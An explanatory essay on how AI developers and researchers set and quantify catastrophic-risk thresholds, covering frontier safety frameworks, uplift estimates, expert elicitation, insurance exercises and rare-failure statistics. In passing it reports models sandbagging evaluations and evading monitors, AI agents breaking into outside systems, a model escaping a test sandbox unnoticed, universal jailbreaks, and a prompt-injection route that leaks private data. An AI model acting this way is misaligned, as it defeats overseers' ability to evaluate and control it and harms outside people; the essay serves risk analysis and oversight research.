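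Meta, which updated its framework in April 2026 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026), starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent. One such outcome in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario leading to this outcome, a small group learns enough to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta then lists abilities that would help such a group, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and a talent for explaining technical material to non-experts, and tests whether the model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario.

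If a model could substantially contribute to a scenario, Meta rates it High and will release it only once safeguards have reduced the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. This is more specific than a requirement to minimise a risk sufficiently, because it names the level that the safeguards have to reach. But a model counts as moderate if it could not substantially contribute to a scenario, so the scheme still depends on what "substantially" means.

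For loss of control, the two outcomes Meta tries to prevent are people losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use. It reasons that many possible disasters would first require one of these failures, so it does not try to list the disasters themselves. Nuclear regulators did something similar when they limited core damage instead of deaths. However, a model that has learned to evade its monitors may look normal, so its failure can be harder to detect than a melted core.

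xAI tried numerical limits on test scores. Its February 2025 draft contained placeholders, including 15% as an example for the Virology Capabilities Test. Leading models had already scored more than twice that, so a frontier model could have met such a limit only with safeguards that blocked many of its answers. The framework that xAI adopted in August had different limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

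Anyone can check whether a model meets these limits, but they are a poor measure of harm. If people sent a million restricted queries, a model just inside the first limit could answer nearly 50,000 of them, and the limit counts a trivial answer the same as a dangerous one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a forum post, calls the thresholds nearly meaningless. It also reports that when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, the company said the model's MASK results raised no serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant, although the limit contained no such exception.

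By June 2026, xAI had moved to qualitative criteria (xAI, 2026). It considers the scale and probability of harm, the adequacy of safeguards and "appropriate safety margins". The two sentences that state these criteria are identical to ones OpenAI had published a month earlier. xAI's section on accepting risk gives no figures.

| Company | Ability that triggers safeguards, for biology | Condition for release |
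|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices making a known threat | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google | Help that adds expected harm at severe scale | An internal body finds the residual risk acceptable |
| Meta | Substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Risk falls to that of a "moderate or lower" model |
| xAI | Results on benchmarks that xAI selects and reviews | xAI finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin |

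### How much uplift is "significant"

The Frontier Model Forum compared its six members' biological thresholds in May 2025 and found that they were slight variations on the idea that a model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Each threshold described this uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", none of which had an agreed definition. The Forum concluded that developers still have to judge how much uplift is acceptable, which may make companies' results hard to compare.

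Suppose 5% of novices complete a laboratory task using only the internet, and 10% complete it with a model's help. One developer could report that the model doubled the success rate, and another that it added only five percentage points. Both would be correct, and a threshold defined only as "significant" help would not determine which of them should add safeguards.

The companies also measured uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with online resources from 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available. As public tools improve, the same model will show less uplift against a current baseline than against a fixed one. Anthropic defined the attacker more fully than most, as someone with a basic scientific background, funding and up to a year to spend. Such details make a trial easier to design, but they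 do not set a limit on how much uplift is acceptable.

### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led trials, it had also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them to take control.

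The 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model further until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. By then, OpenAI had paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. The immediate reason was a separate incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August.

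OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after judging that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight would succeed at least once about half the time. OpenAI therefore also relies on automated filters, account monitoring and restricted access.

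OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. These results came mainly from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The results still matter for capability thresholds because a developer who cannot detect underperformance may place a model below a threshold it has crossed.

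Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But it did not give a probability of severe harm in either announcement, or say how low that probability would have to be. Outsiders could examine the refusal rates and still not know what limit OpenAI had compared them with.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies. It scored them from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest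 with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Scores for defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, were especially low. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies described in words the outcomes they wanted to prevent, and Meta scored 75% for this. xAI specified a level of harm, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But no company gave a probability for a given severity of harm, and almost none described seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept.

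To score higher, a company would have to state how much harm it will accept from each type of risk, and at what probability. It would then set measurable limits for both the model and the safeguards, such as requiring that attempts to trick the model succeed less than 1% of the time. It would also have to model the route to harm to show that meeting the safeguard limit keeps the risk within its tolerance, and commit to stopping if it cannot meet that limit. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable safeguard limit, although xAI's 1 in 20 looks like one. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for risk analysis, so companies have no good example to copy for much of this.

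The grades measure what companies wrote, so a company could earn a high score for a precise but recklessly lenient limit. The grades also depend on the standard the graders chose. The graders work for SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place, and they took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them led. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the absence of any stated probability of harm in the frameworks does not depend on how they were graded.

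Some of the texts have changed since they were graded. The graders had credited Meta with a clear commitment to stop development if safeguards failed. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. The 2026 version lets development proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The decision could be the same, but it depends on a level that Meta has not stated as a probability.

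### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

In 2024 Koessler and her co-authors proposed that companies define how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk threshold might state, for example, that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

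The earlier example of a biological attack can be worked backwards in this way. Suppose a company decides that its model may cause at most one extra attack in 10,000 years. Ten groups a year seek the model's help, and the safeguards stop nine of them. The model may then raise the remaining group's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000, which doubles it. "Significant uplift" can therefore be defined as anything more than a doubling. The model in the example raised the chance tenfold, so it is well over the limit. If the safeguards stopped 99 groups in 100, the limit would be an elevenfold rise and the same model would be within it.

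The main argument for basing capability thresholds on an explicit risk threshold is that it gives a company a reason for where it draws the line. Without a risk threshold, the company cannot explain why it drew the line at novices and not at trained biologists, or show whether its limits for biology and cyberattack are equally strict. An explicit risk threshold also makes it easier to notice when a company loosens its standards. If it starts to tolerate a fivefold rise where it once tolerated a doubling, it has to say whether its safeguards have improved or it now accepts more risk.

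The main argument against calculating capability thresholds from risk limits is that the estimates are unreliable. Nobody knows whether one, ten or 100 groups a year would seek help with a biological attack. With 100 groups and the original safeguards, the model could raise each group's chance of success by only a tenth before breaching the limit. A company that wanted to release a model could choose a number that kept it under the limit, and the calculation would make that choice look more scientific than it was.

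Basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds does not remove this problem, because a threshold derived from a bad estimate will be too high or too low. But the company makes its estimates before it knows how the model performs, and if it publishes them, biologists and security specialists can challenge them. It also has to revise them when the number of attackers or the quality of public defences changes. If the estimates become more reliable, Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds should arguably guide decisions more directly.

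## Building a risk estimate to compare with a limit

A developer that adopts a risk threshold has to estimate how much harm its model is likely to cause. The usual approach is to choose one specific way the harm could happen, break it into events, put a number on each, and combine the numbers. For AI, most of these numbers are uncertain, so the result should be a range, and a wide range can make it impossible to tell whether a model is within its limit.

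### A cyberattack example

Suppose analysts want to estimate the yearly damage from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They need four inputs:

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.5% |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $150 million |

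The groups launch 200 attacks a year. Two succeed without AI and three succeed with it, so AI adds $50 million of damage a year on average.

Here AI raises only the chance of success. It could also draw in new groups, let each group attack more often and help attackers pick richer victims. If it raised all four inputs by 50%, the damage would rise about fivefold, to just over $500 million. If safeguards denied attackers the model's help in four out of five attempts, the average chance of success in the original example would fall to 1.1% and the damage to $110 million.

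Suppose each of the four inputs could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some inputs will be too high while others are too low. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so four inputs have twice the error of one, and the result is uncertain by a factor of 3², or nine. The estimate of $150 million becomes a range from about $17 million to $1.35 billion. Learning one input exactly would narrow the factor only to 6.7. If the analysts had underestimated the criminals on every input, the errors would not cancel, and the true damage could be 81 times the estimate.

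Suppose the limit is $500 million a year. The central estimate is less than a third of that, but the top of the range is far above it. If each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of its estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has a nearly one in five chance of exceeding the limit. A developer could proceed under a rule that uses only the central estimate, but not under one that requires 95% confidence that the harm is below the limit. A threshold must therefore specify both how much harm is acceptable and how sure the developer must be of staying below that level.

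Analysts can be more confident about the relative increase. The two totals share three inputs, so errors in those inputs cancel when analysts divide one total by the other. Whether there are 30 groups or 300, raising the success rate from 1% to 1.5% increases the damage by half. But analysts still need to know the ratio between the two success rates. If they estimate each rate separately to within a factor of three, the ratio could be anything from about 0.3 to 7, and they cannot tell whether AI helps attackers. An experiment that gives AI to some testers and withholds it from others measures the ratio more directly.

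### From a scenario to a list of events

SaferAI, whose staff graded the companies' safety frameworks, has published a detailed method for making such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts by describing each scenario as a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Its categories for cybercrime give 560 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and kept a small set of mostly familiar crimes. They acknowledge that this may miss new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent spreading a self-copying program among autonomous vehicles.

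The next step is to break the attack into events. SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The 1% success rate in the ransomware example might come from three events. The attackers have a 20% chance of getting in, then a 25% chance of spreading to the important machines, then a 20% chance of locking the files before anyone stops them:

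0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.01

The second and third figures are conditional on the attackers having completed the previous step. Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. If they can try both a stolen password, which works 12% of the time, and a flaw in unpatched software, which works 9% of the time, their chance of getting in is 1 − (0.88 × 0.91), or about 20%. If AI raises the chance of exploiting the flaw from 9% to 20%, their chance of getting in rises to about 30% and their chance of overall success to 1.5%. The breakdown thus shows that a specific defence, faster patching, would offset the AI's help.

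Dividing a risk estimate into smaller steps doesn't always improve it. An expert who estimates the overall chance of a break-in can draw on experience of all the ways in, including ones analysts would forget to list. If several experts estimate small steps separately, they may each imagine a different attack, and the combined estimate may not describe any real attack. SaferAI therefore stopped dividing a step once an expert could reasonably estimate it.

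### Tests, incident data and expert judgement

For the baseline without AI, analysts can use police figures, incident reports and security companies' records. These sources are patchy, which makes it hard to calculate how often attacks succeed. Criminals do not publish their failures, and victims may hide successful attacks to protect their reputation. Records of attacks made with AI can still be useful. In a study described by the SaferAI team, Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 incidents to identify typical attacks. They then looked for steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require.

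Estimating the effect of a new model requires tests. Controlled trials with and without AI are the most informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date. SaferAI instead used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from schemes that reward people for finding them. Nobody has data that connect a benchmark score to a criminal's chance of success, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate the relationship. It typically asked how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if it had an AI that could solve a given task and everything easier.

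An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this for one of the six steps in an attack on a large company. The later work covered whole attacks.

### How structured elicitation works, and how accurate it is

Structured expert elicitation collects estimates from several specialists in a way that limits known errors of judgement. SaferAI followed a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for each question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. The experts then discuss their reasons with a facilitator and revise their answers separately. Finally, the analysts combine the revised answers. Working alone at first keeps a confident speaker from setting everyone's starting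 point, and revising separately reduces pressure to agree.

Experts are often overconfident. When researchers ask them questions with known answers, the experts' 90% confidence ranges usually contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. Combining several people's estimates tends to be more accurate than relying on one person, and having them exchange reasons can improve the result further. But this evidence comes from questions whose answers somebody could eventually check. Experts who estimate the effect of an AI that does not exist yet get no feedback on their estimates, and they may all share the same mistaken assumption.

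SaferAI's own exercise shows some of the difficulties. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One estimated that an input would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

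The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts. It does not measure whether the experts are right.

In a separate check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to one expert. The expert objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but spotting a planted error in a familiar attack is easier than predicting how much a future model will help attackers.

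SaferAI combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each input from that expert's range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Using one expert per draw keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, whereas mixing experts would make the errors cancel more than they should.

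### What SaferAI's risk models found

Human experts supplied the with-AI estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to play five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without it. The best AI then solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Expected damage rose again for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Astra's results in 2026 suggest that this hypothetical AI may now be the more relevant comparison. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals. All four inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on one would not have narrowed the range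 much.

The team chose scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference, so seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it seems. The largest relative rise with 2025 AI was for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) by amateurs. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so that result depends more on the simulated experts' general beliefs about AI than on the test scores.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from how they set their ranges. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI used a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose an attack costs at least $10 million, most likely $50 million and at most $390 million. The average is $100 million.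 If a simulated expert lowers the maximum to $90 million and keeps the other two values, the average drops to $50 million. The simulated experts often narrowed their ranges in this way, so expected damage could halve even when their most likely values stayed the same.

The simulated experts and the humans could be compared directly in the small-company ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the inputs compounded these gaps, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. There is no record of the true figure to show which group was closer. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because that AI could solve the easier ones too.

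Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers could use the AI without any safeguards, and did not model how defenders would respond. They also recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find these hard to include in an average. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack most needs a defence.

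The nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime. To compare one of them with an overall limit, a regulator would have to decide what share of the total it represents. If the limit on all attacks were $500 million a year and one scenario represented a tenth of the total, that scenario's limit would be $50 million a year. British aviation regulators similarly divided their limit among an assumed 100 failure conditions. The share assigned to an AI scenario would also be an assumption.

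### Wider coverage with coarser estimates

SaferAI examined a few scenarios closely. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" can be more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI systems, which, unlike reactors, can't be divided into parts with known failure rates.

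Assessors start from four aspects of the system and its surroundings: what it can do, what specialist knowledge it has, which tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, such as skilful manipulation, and from incompetence, such as a wrong diagnosis. They also consider combinations of aspects, because an AI with hacking knowledge is more dangerous if it also has privileged access to a network.

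For each danger, the assessors trace a path from the system to the harm. For example, if an AI assistant can add outside documents to its reference library, an attacker could plant one that contains hidden instructions. The assistant might later retrieve that document while answering an ordinary question and follow the instructions, sending private data to the attacker. Assessors can also start from a harm and work backwards to its possible causes, as engineers do with fault trees.

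They then assign the harm one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and choose a band for its likelihood. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that the AI has the ability, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If these were 50%, 10% and 2%, the result would be 1 in 1,000.

The bands are wide, often covering a factor of ten, so that assessors do not give an exact probability for something that has never happened. Assessors must write down their evidence and assumptions for every path. If team members disagree, they compare reasons and lean towards the highest reasonable estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. A spreadsheet then combines the results into a report card with separate scores for different kinds of harm.

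Bands avoid misleading decimals, but they do not remove uncertainty. If each of three probabilities could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, their product could vary by a factor of 1,000. An assessor also cannot say whether a system passes if the limit is 1 in 300 and the estimate falls between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Leaning towards high estimates is a sensible precaution for one danger, but doing so at every step may make the total far too high. The spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. An important test will be whether separate teams reach similar results for the same AI.

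### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Insurers mostly estimate losses from past claims. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main obstacle to estimating AI risk comes before any calculation, because analysts cannot assign probabilities to disasters they have not imagined. People tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. The paper proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically.

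*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) suggests a practical way to start, based on an American terrorism insurance programme. Congress created the programme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers with at least $10 million in relevant premiums to estimate what they would have to pay. More than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the 2023 disaster exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

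In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specifies the crash site and the length of the cloud outage so that all insurers price the same event. In *TRIA has never paid a claim*, Recamara (2026) reports that the Treasury's model of such an attack produced $14.6 billion in insured losses, 88% in a type of cover that the programme was not designed to handle. Finding a gap like this before an attack is useful even if the total is wrong.

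Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI disasters. They argue that insurers already have the statisticians and computers, and that a cyberattack or an epidemic causes similar kinds of loss whether or not AI was involved. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They concede that an AI disaster could be global and could trigger other disasters, but reply that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001.

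The main limitation is that the exercise estimates severity but not likelihood, because insurers assume the attack has happened and work out the cost. In the ransomware example, this would improve the figure of $50 million per success but not the estimates of how many groups there are, how many attempts they make or how likely they are to succeed. It also weakens the claim by Carpenter and his co-authors that underwriting would reduce the emphasis on the least plausible disasters, since an insurer can estimate the cost of an impossible event as easily as that of a likely one. The terrorism programme has never paid a claim, so nobody has been able to check the estimates against losses from an attack large enough to trigger a payment.

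Insured losses are also only part of the harm. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as withdrawing from AI risks. An insurer whose policies exclude AI could correctly answer that a disaster would cost it nothing, so the government would have to ask about total damage. Insurers would then be estimating losses they do not expect to pay, without the financial stake that makes their ordinary estimates credible.

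### Are rough numbers better than none?

The strongest reason to use numbers is that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if a company predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, somebody has to explain why. Numbers also make disagreements specific, so two experts who argue about whether a model is dangerous may discover that they agree about its abilities and differ only about how many groups would use it. A company that gives no number is still assuming something about how many attackers there are, without stating it.

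The danger of false precision is greatest when a company estimates the risk of its own product. In the ransomware example, a company could choose the lowest plausible value for each of the four inputs. Each choice would be defensible on its own, but together they would reduce the estimate from $150 million a year to less than $2 million. Officials who saw only the final figure would not know that the same evidence could support an estimate thousands of times higher. Even an honest range covers only the uncertainty in the inputs, not the possibility that the risk model itself is wrong.

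This is a good reason not to accept a single number as proof that a company meets a limit. It is a weaker objection to publishing a range with its inputs, because outsiders can then replace a doubtful input and see how much the estimate changes. American nuclear regulators made a similar distinction when they used early risk assessments to review their rules but not to license plants.

Checking predictions about AI will be harder than the example of a tenfold increase suggests. AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly, so a rise in losses after a model's release may have another cause, and losses may stay flat because better defences offset the harm the model adds. Murray and colleagues therefore want to record their predictions before researchers run controlled studies of how much AI helps people carry out attacks. These studies could show how well experts can predict an attacker's chance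 of success from a benchmark score, though they cannot measure the number of criminals or the cost of a catastrophe.

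## Why rare, extreme harms are hard to quantify

Testing can accurately measure how often a common failure occurs, but showing that a failure is extremely rare usually takes more testing than anyone can do. Analysts can instead calculate the risk from its parts, as they do for reactors and for AI-assisted cybercrime. However, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be far greater than the probability it produces.

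### The limits of testing

Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines running at once. If the system failed once during testing, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

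Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software that people's lives depend on. They also rejected reliability growth models as a way around the problem. These models predict how reliable a program will become from how the gaps between failures lengthen as programmers find and fix faults. They still need too much testing, because nobody can safely predict a rate of one failure in a billion hours from gaps of a few hundred hours.

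The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system keeps working if one version fails. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of the failures come from a mistake that both teams made, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli doubted that the failures would be independent. Engineers could check this only by counting joint failures, which happen too rarely to give a usable count.

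In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguished between making software reliable and demonstrating that it is reliable. Engineers may sometimes achieve the required reliability without being able to prove it, because a record without failures supports only modest predictions. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and there is no prior view of its failure rate, the usual Bayesian calculation gives it a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After 10,000 hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 10,000, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting another billion.

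Less extreme limits are easier to test. To show that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours, testers need 30,000 hours without a failure, which 100 machines can complete in under two weeks. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warned that engineers who merely follow a development standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

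AI developers can test much faster than aircraft manufacturers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, because a model's failure rate can vary greatly with its circumstances.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and related work and found no other case as severe, a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But three of the four cases came from roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the models might have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. In a separate British test that deliberately provided internet access, Claude Mythos 5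 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These figures cover different models and actions, so they are not strictly comparable, but the first rate alone would have given no reason to expect the British result.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Physicists could not test whether a particle collider would destroy the Earth, so they had to calculate the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. An overall estimate must also include the chance that the argument is flawed. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

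P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The result is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

This risk is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong, so lowering the report's own figure would make almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would cause a disaster. With a figure that low, essentially all the risk comes from the chance that the physicist's reasoning was wrong.

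A 1 in 1,000 chance of error may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Papers can also contain serious errors without being bad enough to retract.

Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

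The safety case for the Brookhaven collider included an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, far greater than the reported risk of less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the analysis and still found a very low risk, below one in a trillion per year.

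A flawed argument could overstate a risk as well as understate it, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it could be too low by far more. The same correction for possible flaws barely changes a high estimate, moving 10% to perhaps 10.001%.

The chance of disaster if a safety argument is wrong is harder to estimate than the chance that the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has much idea how likely disaster would be if the argument for the Large Hadron Collider were wrong. The chance could be far below 1 in 1,000, since a mistake in the argument does not make dangerous black holes any more physically possible. For AI, a very low figure is harder to defend because people have already described plausible routes to disaster, such as someone starting an epidemic with a model's help.

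Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. The physicists at CERN made three arguments. First, they argued that any black holes their collider produced would quickly evaporate. Second, they argued that a black hole would have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, and that even a stable one could not do so. Third, if both arguments failed, cosmic rays should have created similar black holes inside dense stars and destroyed those stars, yet astronomers can see that the stars have survived.

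An AI developer trying to meet Russell's limit would need similarly strong arguments. If its safety argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it was wrong, the risk from this flaw alone would be 1 in 100,000. That is a thousand times the more lenient end of his range, however low the developer's own estimate was.

### Attackers, new models and shared faults

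The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is constant across trials, but people who attack an AI model learn from their failures and from one another. In December 2025, the UK government reported that testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. But once somebody publishes such a method, others can use it without repeating the work. An attack that had failed 3,000 times in tests could then succeed almost every time, even though the model had not changed.

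Replacing a model also makes earlier measurements less useful, and outside testers may not get to examine the new model before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 in advance. AISI did test its successor, Mythos 5.2, and a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that the results were worse than for older models. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while a program monitored their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

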